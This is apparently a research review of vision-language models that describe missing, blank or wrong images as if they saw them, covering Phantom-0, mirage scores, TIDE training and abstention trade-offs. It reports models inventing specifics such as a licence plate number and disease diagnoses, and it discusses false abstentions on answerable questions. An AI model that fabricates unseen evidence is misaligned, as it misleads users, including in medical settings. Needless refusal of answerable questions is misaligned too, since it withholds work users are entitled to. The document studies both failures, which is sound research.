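Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no image attached. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and crowds. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent the questions through the developers' APIs, with no other instructions. If a question could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

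The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all among the leading models of late 2025. All of them described nonexistent images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. *mirage lesson plan*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Virginia, gives approximate averages from the paper's chart: 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

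The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and reported exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each adding anatomical details that fit its answer.

GPT-5 also marked the replies, counting each one as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor showed any uncertainty. This rule would miss a detailed description of an X-ray that ended with "though I can't be certain", and it might wrongly count a refusal to give medical advice. None of Phantom-0's questions come with an image, so a model that always claimed to see nothing would get a perfect score.

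### Prompts that imply an image

The rates rose when the prompt implied more strongly that an image was present. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a type of instruction common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then described a nonexistent image 90% to 100% of the time. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" before the question also raised the rates sharply.

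The same models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the APIs. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have safeguards against this error. But when they added the line about an attachment in the apps too, the rates became similar to those from the APIs. The apps' protection seems to depend on the user not implying that there is an image.

Ahmed and colleagues got a different result with the instruction about visual evidence, which lowered the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 44.7% to 31.2%. An instruction to answer directly raised it to 89.9%. The models differ, and the instruction may also play a different role. Their counterfactual images are blank or wrong, so a model that follows the instruction has something to inspect and may notice the problem. Phantom-0 provides no image, so the instruction mainly adds a false suggestion that one exists.

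Phantom-0 may therefore partly measure how readily a model accepts what the user implies. Even the plain question about a fracture implies both an X-ray and a fracture. This doesn't excuse the answers, since a person would ask where the X-ray was, but it means that a single mirage rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

The prompt may also have influenced the paper's finding that diagnoses from imagined medical images lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a "final diagnosis" from each of five kinds of image, including skin photos and heart traces, while stating that there was one attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single responses, but they were outnumbered by diseases as a whole, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A request for a final diagnosis of "my skin mole" suggests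 that something may be wrong. When a Phantom-0 question asked only whether a chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, GPT-5 described the X-ray as normal.

### The mirage score

Models can also answer many benchmark questions correctly without the images. For each model and benchmark, Asadi and colleagues calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the images}}{\text{accuracy with the images}} \times 100\%$$

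GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

The paper gives exact counts for three models on three of the benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). The last column of the table shows the models' accuracy with images on the questions that none of them had answered correctly without images.

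| Benchmark and model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | Accuracy with images on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 39.1% |
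| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 72.8% |

These counts don't fully support the paper's claim that every model, on every benchmark, scored more without images than it gained from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its gain on MedXpertQA-MM was also slightly larger than its score without images.

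Lucky guesses also raise the score. MicroVQA's questions have five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's score from 71% to 57% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 47% to 25%. The effect is greater on VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that got 75% right with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

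The mirage score mainly measures how predictable the answers are from the questions, which also determines how much a model loses by ignoring images in training. A high score does not show that a model lacks restraint. For most of the benchmarks, the prompt required the model to select exactly one answer, so it could abstain only by violating the instruction.

The score also doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them. On MMMU-Pro, the models got 67% to 73% of the remaining questions right with the images, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the images clearly helped. On MicroVQA they got only 15% to 23% right, about the rate expected by chance. Either the microscope images helped little with those questions, or the questions were unusually hard or had wrong labels.

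Asadi and colleagues propose this filtering, which they call B-Clean, as a fairer way to compare models. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark and changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks. But some of the removed questions may well need the image. If three models each picked at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

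It is harder to tell whether a model used an image that it did receive. Ben-Levi and colleagues compare a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, and use the comparison to label some with-image answers as mirage-like. They treat this label as a proxy, which is sensible because a model asked the color of a yellow banana will answer "yellow" whether or not it uses the image.

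### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took 100,000 of its training questions, removed the X-rays, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on the remaining text. On held-out questions, this "super-guesser" outscored all the leading vision-language models it was compared with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions during its original training.

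We can learn little about radiology from this result. The super-guesser was trained on 100,000 questions written like the test's, so it could learn which kinds of option tend to be right. Those patterns don't help a radiologist who answers from the X-ray. But the result shows that some image-anchored data only weakly reward a model for using the image. If a developer used ReXVQA's training questions for visual instruction tuning, a model could learn to answer many of them well from the text alone.

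The super-guesser also generated explanations that were similar to, and sometimes indistinguishable from, the reference explanations. A fluent explanation of what an X-ray shows is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

### Telling the model that the image is gone

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare this approach with simply leaving the image out. To get guesses, they told the model in the prompt that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked it to make its best guess from its knowledge and write down its reason.

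Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. GPT-5.1 did better without the added passage in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. This split would be very unlikely if the two prompts worked equally well.

The paper's explanation is that a model answers conservatively, from the obvious content of the question, when the prompt indicates that the image is missing. Without that indication, the model behaves as though it had an image and makes up a description of it, drawing on hidden patterns in the benchmark. If so, developers who ask models to guess would underestimate how many of their questions a model can answer without the image.

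The wording of the added passage allows a simpler explanation. Besides revealing that the image was gone, the passage included instructions to guess, to draw on the model's own knowledge and to give a written reason. Any of these could lower accuracy. For instance, a model that draws on its knowledge of cell biology may rely less on clues such as one option being longer than the others.

Memorisation could also explain the drop. All three benchmarks are public, so their questions may have been in the models' training data. An unusual passage would make the prompt look less like the version in that data. In the same paper, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which fits this explanation. A model could recognise a test this way without imagining a picture.

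A few more runs could help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask for a written reason in both conditions, or state that the image is missing without mentioning a guess. They could also ask for a best guess while supplying the image. If accuracy fell in that case too, the wording would be at least partly responsible. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference, and the comparison used only one model.

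GPT-5.1 had to choose an option in both conditions. Whichever explanation is right, the drop in accuracy does not show restraint, because a worse guess is no more faithful to the evidence than a better one.

### Blank and wrong images

Removing an image shortens the model's input, while replacing it with a blank or wrong image keeps the input the same length. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 combinations of question and image from ten areas, including medical scans, documents and video. The combinations were split equally among the right image, a wrong image from the same area, a wrong image from another area, and a black rectangle.

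Their mirage rate is the share of all inputs for which the model answered despite a blank or wrong image. A quarter of the inputs had the right image, so the rate cannot exceed 75%. Multiplying it by 4/3 gives the share of inputs with a blank or wrong image that the model answered. Some same-area swaps may be harmless, because a question about one chest X-ray can often apply to another. The last column therefore assumes that the model answered every same-area swap and that all those answers were excusable. It shows the lowest share of the other inputs with a blank or wrong image that the model could have answered.

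| Model | Published mirage rate | Share of all blank and wrong images answered | Lowest possible share for black and other-area images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 76% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.9% | 92% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.3% | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.6% | 98% | 97% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |

Even on this generous assumption, every model answered most questions that came with a black rectangle or an image from another area. In one example, GPT-5.4 received an unrelated image with a question about a feature near the abdominal wall and answered "the liver".

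The prompt probably raised these figures, because it asked for only an answer and left models little room to express doubt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered for 98% of the blank and wrong images in this test. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar rate, 89.9%, when they told the same model to answer directly, but only 44.7% when they did not. When Miah and colleagues asked models to classify the image as well as answer, several of the stronger models identified most of the bad inputs.

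Their marking was also coarse, because GPT-4o mini judged only whether a reply expressed uncertainty. A single letter in reply to a multiple-choice question would therefore count as a mirage even though it describes nothing. Ahmed and colleagues used a stricter judge, which compares each reply with a caption of the image the model actually received. They checked this judge against 420 labels from people who did not know its verdicts. Even with this stricter judge, the mirage rate on bad inputs ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% across ten models before any training to reduce it.

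Many of the mismatches were easy to detect. Miah and colleagues built a filter that uses a frozen CLIP encoder, a successor to the type LLaVA uses, to score how well parts of the image match the question. Used alone, the filter let through about 10% of the blank and wrong images. But when one ReXVQA chest X-ray was swapped for another, its score was no better than chance at telling the right image from the wrong one.

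### Questions the image cannot settle

Replacing the image tests whether a model detects bad evidence. The lidded cups are a different problem because the photo is the right one but doesn't contain the answer. Benchmarks of unanswerable questions are closer to that case, though they vary in what they require of a model.

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* adapts multiple-choice questions from MMBench to create three types of unsolvable question. *CLIP-UP* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting such questions, summarises the three types. The examples in the table apply them to the kitchen photo.

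| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | Every option is incorrect | Which appliance is next to the cups? Toaster, blender or microwave |
| Incompatible answer set | The options do not fit the question | Which appliance is next to the cups? Monday, Tuesday or Friday |
| Incompatible visual question | The question does not fit the image | What colour is the horse? Brown, white or black |

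Most of the models tested, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, struggled to withhold an answer. LLaVA-1.5 did adequately on the ordinary questions but poorly on the altered ones. These results clearly show a failure to resist a forced choice, but they are weaker evidence of how models handle missing information. In the appliance examples, the photo plainly shows a kettle, and the model only has to reject the options. The horse question has a false premise, much like LRV-Instruction's negative instructions.

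*TUBench* (2024) has 2,354 questions, of which 1,151 are unanswerable. Its developers used ten strategies to make questions unanswerable. One is to delete a key condition that the image doesn't supply either. For the kitchen photo, they might start with "If each cup holds 200 ml, how much do both hold?" and delete the 200 ml. The photo would still show two cups, but nobody could work out the answer from it.

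*TUBench* tested 28 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and found the task challenging for them. Unlike Phantom-0, it also includes 1,203 answerable questions. People also assessed the explanations that six of the stronger proprietary models gave with their answers.

Explanations matter because a model can refuse a question without considering the image. *VisionTrap* (2025) put 500 unanswerable questions to several models. PaliGemma answered most of them with the same apology, that as a base model it had not been trained for such a question. Counting refusals might credit this as abstention, but the reply has nothing to do with what the image shows. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini sometimes gave a relevant reason, such as that goldfish don't have dreams anyone could decode. In other cases they answered from resemblance, for example by inferring from a fish tail that an object had "aquatic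 properties".

### The strongest current models

A web search in early December 2026 found no Phantom-0 results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in vision, but we can't infer from them how the model replies when there is no image.

The most recent evidence on mirages in leading models therefore concerns slightly older systems, and the reporting is inconsistent about which ones. Miah and colleagues give their main results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, but a later table on answer quality lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 instead. Unless this is a labelling mistake, some of the results may come from considerably older models.

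Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) includes a measure of "input hallucinations", in which a model misrepresents what it has received. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to that document, the test includes 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, and another 500 that ask for work requiring tools the model doesn't have. The test is similar to Phantom-0 but covers missing inputs in general.

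Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists no test with missing images in its contents. It does report that Mythos 5.1 is less likely to hallucinate inputs than previous models, based on an audit in which one model probes another in simulated scenarios and a third scores the behaviour. The scores are useful for comparing models but can't be converted into a mirage rate.

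The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. If both results hold, the model became more careful about what it had received but more likely to answer from memory. Better handling of missing inputs may therefore not make a model more restrained elsewhere.

### From behaviour back to training

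These tests show that many released models don't limit their answers to the evidence when an image is missing or wrong, at least under ordinary prompts. The tests can't show which part of training failed to teach them to do so, because the models learned from text, images with text, written instructions and graded answers, and outsiders usually don't know the details.

Asadi and colleagues nevertheless call the mirage "a systematic artifact of joint image-text training". They note that the newest version of a model can have a higher average mirage rate than an older one, which might mean further training makes the problem worse. But successive versions differ in many ways, and Phantom-0 was not run on text-only models for comparison.

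The super-guesser is some evidence that joint training is not the only cause. It never received an image, yet it learned to write convincing explanations of X-rays from questions and answers about them. Learning from text written as if an image were present therefore seems to be enough in some cases. Ordinary image-anchored data don't show a model what to do when the image is missing, so it may keep writing as if it had one. Rewards for guessing could have the same effect.

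To separate these causes, researchers need to train copies of one model on different data and then test each copy without the image. Ahmed and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind and found that further training on correctly matched images made mirages far more common. This result is stronger evidence about image-anchored instructions than any mirage rate for a finished commercial model.

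## Training models to decline when the image does not hold the answer

Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), trains a model to keep answering when it has the right image and to decline when it doesn't.

### How TIDE works

Every training question appears four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. The ten domains include chest X-rays, pathology slides, scanned documents and video frames. A question about an X-ray might appear with that X-ray, a black image, another patient's X-ray and an invoice. With the right image, the target is the ordinary answer, typically a single word or option letter. With the black image, it is "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." With either wrong image, it is a similar sentence saying that the image does not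 show what the question asks about.

Stage 1 of the training adjusts only the connector between the image encoder and the language model. It compares five images for each question, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{s_k/0.2}}$$

Here s_k is the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the question and of image k, and s_0 is the score of the right image. The loss falls as the right image's score rises above the others. Stage 1 never uses the answers.

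Stage 2 freezes the connector and trains small matrices added to the language model. It uses the standard loss for visual instruction tuning, averaged over the four versions of each question, including those with blank and wrong images, which ordinary data leave out. The 3,000 training questions give 12,000 examples, but training uses only 3,200 of them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stage 2 takes about half an hour on one GPU.

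The test has 1,000 other questions, each with the same four kinds of image. None of its images or question texts appear in training. Earlier work on the project had used 712 of these questions, but the mirage rate also fell sharply on the remaining 288.

The judge is GPT-5.5, which reads a caption in place of the image. It answers four yes-or-no questions about each reply:

- Does the reply give a substantive answer?
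- Does it say that the image is blank, unrelated or insufficient?
- Does it describe what the image really shows?
- Does it describe the subject of the question as if it were there?

When the image is blank or wrong, a reply always counts as a mirage if the answer to the last question is "yes". Otherwise, it counts as a mirage unless it points out the problem or describes the wrong image correctly. This judge is too strict. On a sample that people also labelled, its labels gave a mirage rate of 39.0%, compared with 24.6% from the people's labels. But the people's labels also show a large drop in the mirage rate, from 39.4% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 11.8% after training.

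### What the training achieved

Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten models in 15 training runs. The share of blank and wrong images that led to a mirage fell in every run. It ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. The improvement depended heavily on the kind of image, as these averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show.

| Image supplied | Measure | Original model | After TIDE |
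|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, another domain | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can recognise a black rectangle without reading the question, but to reject the wrong chest X-ray, it has to check whether the X-ray shows what the question describes. TIDE removed only about a third of the mirages on such same-domain images. On the 72-billion-parameter version of the model, it eliminated mirages on black images but removed an even smaller share of those on same-domain images, lowering the rate from 30.2% to about 26%.

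The improvement carried over without further training to MMStar, a benchmark from outside the ten domains. The mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, accuracy with the right image stayed at about 56%, and false abstention rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. However, this test used the training run with the least false abstention, so other runs might have shown more of it, and the blank images were again black rectangles.

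All of TIDE's examples include an image, so they don't cover cases like the kitchen photo failing to load. The nearest evidence comes from HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions, 178 of which have no image. The trained model declined to answer 45% of these, while the original declined none. The two models had about the same accuracy on the full benchmark.

The trained model was also less affected by the instruction to answer directly, which doubled the original model's mirage rate but raised the trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

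### Which examples made the difference

To find out which training examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using stage 2 alone, changing only the training data between versions. They tested each version on 500 further questions. The first four columns of numbers give mirage rates on blank and wrong images, and the last two give results for the right images.

| Training examples | All bad images | Black | Same domain | Other domain | False abstention | Accuracy |
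|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Right and black | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Right and same-domain wrong | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 53.8% |
| Right and other-domain wrong | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% | 58.2% |
| Right and both kinds of wrong | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% | 47.2% |
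| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Right and black, with random wrong images | 5.8% | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% | 48.4% |
| Right images, with generic refusals | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| LRV-Instruction | 73.9% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% | 54.0% |

Training only on the right images is ordinary visual instruction tuning on a small scale. It made the model more accurate when it had the right image, but raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. In this experiment, image-anchored instructions made the model less likely to decline when the evidence was missing.

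Part of the increase may come from the form of the answers. A model trained to reply with one word has little room to mention that the image is wrong, and instructing a model to answer directly, without any training, had nearly as large an effect. But LRV-Instruction, whose answers are often full sentences, also raised the rate to 73.9%. Its training in rejecting objects that aren't in the photo, such as a hot air balloon, did not teach the model to notice when it had been given the wrong photo.

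Training on black images eliminated mirages on black images but did not reduce them on wrong images. Training on both kinds of wrong image transferred better, cutting the mirage rate on black images from 72.4% to 21.8%. The model seems to have learned a narrow rule about black rectangles from the black images, and something closer to checking the image against the question from the wrong ones.

The version with generic refusals tests whether practice at declining is enough. Three quarters of its examples paired the right image with a question that can't be answered from any photo, such as who took it or what happened next. These questions resemble the one about the lidded cups. The model was trained to answer them with the same sentence that TIDE uses for wrong images. The trained model produced mirages on 77.3% of blank and wrong images, and two further training runs gave similar results.

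Ahmed and colleagues conclude that this model learned to refuse certain kinds of question, because it tried to answer at least 95% of the questions with bad images in seven domains, but only 37% to 42% in the three domains about reading documents and text in photos, where the questions resemble the refusal examples. But the model declined only 0.4% of questions overall when it had the right image, so the image must also have affected whether it answered in those three domains, and wording cannot be the whole explanation. Learning to decline open questions may have carried over a little to wrong images. There were only 36 refusal questions, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a richer set might transfer better.

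Training with random wrong images produced a mirage rate of 5.8%, against 6.1% with the deceptively similar images TIDE chose. In two other runs, the random images did slightly worse, by 1.7 and 1.8 points. These results suggest that developers need not choose similar images. However, about 15% of the random images came from the same domain as the question, and these may have been enough, since training with only other-domain images left the same-domain mirage rate at 47.8%. The experiment did not test removing the same-domain images while keeping everything else fixed.

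Stage 1 contributed much less than stage 2. Used alone, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on the main test from 45.0% to 72.6%, even though it had trained the model to match questions with images. On MMStar, stage 2 alone reached 7.3%, compared with 5.2% for both stages together. The other nine models were not tested with stage 2 alone.

TIDE barely tests the question about the lidded cups. In its training data, every right image comes with an ordinary answer, so a model could learn to answer any question as long as the image is the right one. But as Ahmed and colleagues blurred the right images more heavily, the version trained with stage 2 alone went from declining 22.2% of questions to 74.8%. It may have declined more because the answer was no longer visible, or only because heavily blurred images resemble blank ones.

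### Training on "I don't know"

Cha and colleagues trained models on questions that at least one human annotator was unsure about, so their data include some questions that even the right photo doesn't answer. LLaVA-1.5 expressed uncertainty on 3.73% of the 6,624 test questions when trained on its usual data. Adding the "I don't know" examples raised this to 83.67%. GPT-4V, without this training, expressed uncertainty on 41.97%.

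The scoring overstates the improvement. A reply counts as correct if it contains any of 16 phrases, including "unknown", "not sure" and "sorry", even if a guess follows. A model that said "I don't know" to everything would score 100%. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the model expresses doubt when it shouldn't.

Other results give some idea of that drawback. Accuracy on VQAv2 as a whole fell from 75% to 69.5%, although accuracy on OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, rose from 68.8% to 73.6%. These scores may miss some unnecessary hedging, because a reply counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. If the image showed a cup of tea, "I'm not sure, it could be tea or coffee" would count as correct and would also pass the test of uncertainty.

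The drawback is clearer on POPE's adversarial set, where LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose slightly, from 81.2% to 82.4%, but its "yes" rate fell from 55.7% to 39.9%. These figures imply that it wrongly said "yes" to about 8% of absent objects, down from 25%, but recognised only 72% of the objects that were present, down from 87%. Training the model to say "I don't know" seems to have made it less likely to say "yes", even when the object was in the photo.

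### What the photo doesn't show and what the model doesn't know

Suppose the kettle has an unusual design and the user asks who made it. The photo shows the kettle clearly enough for a collector to recognise the maker. A model that doesn't recognise the maker should say so, but it would be wrong to say that the photo doesn't show it. No one could tell from the photo what is in the lidded cups, however much they knew. A more knowledgeable model should therefore answer more questions about makers, but it should still decline to say what the cups contain.

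Cha and colleagues tried to separate these cases. Nobody could answer their "unanswerable" questions from the photo, but a model with enough knowledge might answer their "don't know" questions even if the annotator couldn't. They suggest that a model with more knowledge than people would express doubt often in the first category and less often in the second. Their trained LLaVA-1.5 did not show this difference, expressing doubt on 89.44% of the "unanswerable" questions and 92.03% of the "don't know" questions. Its training did little to teach the distinction, since the target answers in both categories expressed the annotators' doubts, regardless of what the model could answer.

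Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, trained models to say "I don't know" when a question goes beyond their knowledge. They selected clear photos with questions that require specialised facts and had the model answer each question ten times. If at least seven answers were right, they labelled the fact as known and made the correct answer the training target. Otherwise, the target was "I don't know". This gave 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, about 60% of them known.

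They compared plain fine-tuning with three forms of preference training: direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two variants of it, CPO and ORPO. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 as shares of all test questions. A refusal counts as correct if the model had failed to answer that question reliably. For the last two columns, the prompt also told the model to admit when it did not know the answer and gave two examples.

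| Training | Right answers | Correct refusals | Right answers, prompted | Correct refusals, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 45.5% | 12.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.4% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 36.8% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 42.8% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 40.0% | 26.5% |

Song and colleagues add right answers and correct refusals to get a "truthful rate". Their headline result is a rise in this rate from 57.9% to 67.3% for CPO with the prompt. That was a good trade, since correct refusals rose by 12.1 points and right answers fell by 2.7. Plain fine-tuning produced the most refusals, but right answers fell by 11.4 points without the prompt and 17.9 with it. In the text, Song and colleagues name ORPO as the best method for this model without the prompt, at 60.0%, but their table gives plain fine-tuning 67.1%. The truthful rate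 counts a correct refusal the same as a right answer, so it doesn't show how much less useful the fine-tuned model had become.

The model's probabilities for "I don't know" also show a general shift towards refusing. After ORPO training, the average log-probability per token rose from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown questions and from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. The gap widened, as it should, but most of the increase was common to both.

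This training may also help when the photo is inadequate. On unanswerable VizWiz questions, plain fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 84.3% to 95.6%. But the test counted only refusals, so a model that had become more reluctant to answer any question would have scored just as well. A test on science questions is more informative because the model knew the answers to half of them. On that test, ORPO raised correct refusals from 25.8% to 35.7% but lowered correct answers from 30.3% to 28.1%.

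The two kinds of training need different labels. TIDE's examples can be reused because whether an image supports an answer doesn't depend on the model, while Song and colleagues have to test each new model to find out what it knows. Their procedure would also mislabel a lucky guess about the photo. If the recorded answer for the lidded cups were "tea" and the model guessed it seven times out of ten, the procedure would count the cups' contents as known and train the model to keep saying "tea".

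### When declining is worth the cost

Whether TIDE benefits a user depends on how often images are missing or wrong, and on how much worse a mirage is than an unnecessary refusal. Let m be the share of questions that come with a bad image, M the mirage rate on those questions and F the false abstention rate on the rest, with 0 for the original model and 1 for the trained one. If a mirage costs the user k times as much as a false abstention, the trained model is better when

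$$k \cdot m\,(M_0 - M_1) > (1 - m)(F_1 - F_0)$$

The table applies this to the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in the random seed, a number that affects details such as the order of the examples. The original model had a mirage rate of 45.0% and a false abstention rate of 2.6%. The false abstention rate for the last run was calculated from the reported average. The last two columns give the share of bad images above which the trained model is better.

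| Run | Mirages | False abstentions | Break-even share, k = 1 | Break-even share, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 35% | 5.1% |
| Seed 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 36% | 5.4% |
| Seed 3 | 12.1% | about 7% | 12% | 1.3% |

Suppose 50 of a user's 1,000 questions come with a bad image. The seed 0 model would prevent about 15 mirages and add about 9 false abstentions, which most users would accept. The seed 2 model would prevent about 20 mirages but add more than 210 false abstentions. It would be worth using only if a mirage were about 11 times as bad as a false abstention, as it might be for a medical diagnosis.

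The runs seem to differ mainly in their threshold for declining. On the development questions, Ahmed and colleagues lowered the probability of the token that begins a refusal, which cut the seed 2 model's false abstention rate from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised its mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. A developer can adjust the balance between these two errors after training. The paper's lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, looks less impressive because it comes from a run of InternVL3-8B that refused 44.3% of the questions it could have answered from the right image.

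The formula favours the trained model less in a hospital where the usual mistake is attaching another patient's scan. For wrong images from the same domain, TIDE lowered the average mirage rate by only 13.1 points, while false abstention rose by 12.2 points. With k = 10, the trained model would be better only if more than 8.5% of scans were wrong. False abstention also varies across question sets. In an earlier version of the study, the trained model was given the right images and declined 64% of pathology questions but none from MMMU-Pro, though each set had only 39 questions.

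However, a false abstention doesn't always replace a right answer. The model trained only on right images reached 56.2% accuracy, while the one trained on all four kinds reached 51.8% and declined 22.2% of the questions. If the two were otherwise equally good, only about a fifth of the refusals replaced right answers, and the rest replaced wrong ones. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one therefore loses much less than the break-even shares suggest.

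Simpler methods also reduce mirages, but with similar or higher rates of false abstention. Instructing the original model to abstain when necessary lowered its mirage rate to 7.0% but raised false abstention to 38.0%. A filter using SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, had a mirage rate of 6.0% and a false abstention rate of 25.8%, about as good as the seed 2 model on the same questions. But the trained model correctly answered 45.4% of the questions paired with the right image, compared with 38.4% for the filtered original. Unlike a filter, which can only discard answers, training can also improve the ones that remain.

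## What models register internally when evidence is missing

Training on blank and wrong images may have taught Qwen2.5-VL to notice when an image doesn't fit the question. Or the model could already detect the mismatch, and the training only taught it to say so. In the second case, restraint would require only a way for the model to act on information it already has, not better vision. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, argue that current models have this information but lack a way to act on it. They compare models' replies to a question, their replies when asked whether the question can be answered, and their internal states just before they reply.

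### A test with fewer clues

A good score on a test of unanswerable questions doesn't prove that a model checked the question against the image, because sometimes the question or the image alone is enough to show that no answer is possible. He and Chen gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the question or only the image from several benchmarks, then trained small classifiers on its internal states. On *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, the classifiers separated solvable from unsolvable items with 90% accuracy when the model saw only the question and its options. On the table questions in *TUBench*, they reached 99.7% when it saw only the image, because the benchmark's developers had made those questions unanswerable by blanking out cells.

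Their own benchmark, VAD-R, uses unedited photos and removes these clues in three steps:

1. A large Qwen model wrote questions about the photos and explained why each could or couldn't be answered. After a first quality check, 30,386 remained.
2. A classifier that saw only the wording predicted which questions were answerable. He and Chen kept roughly the third on which it did worst, 8,357 in all.
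3. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked the 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions against the photos. Only 926 passed, and an equal number of answerable questions completed the set.

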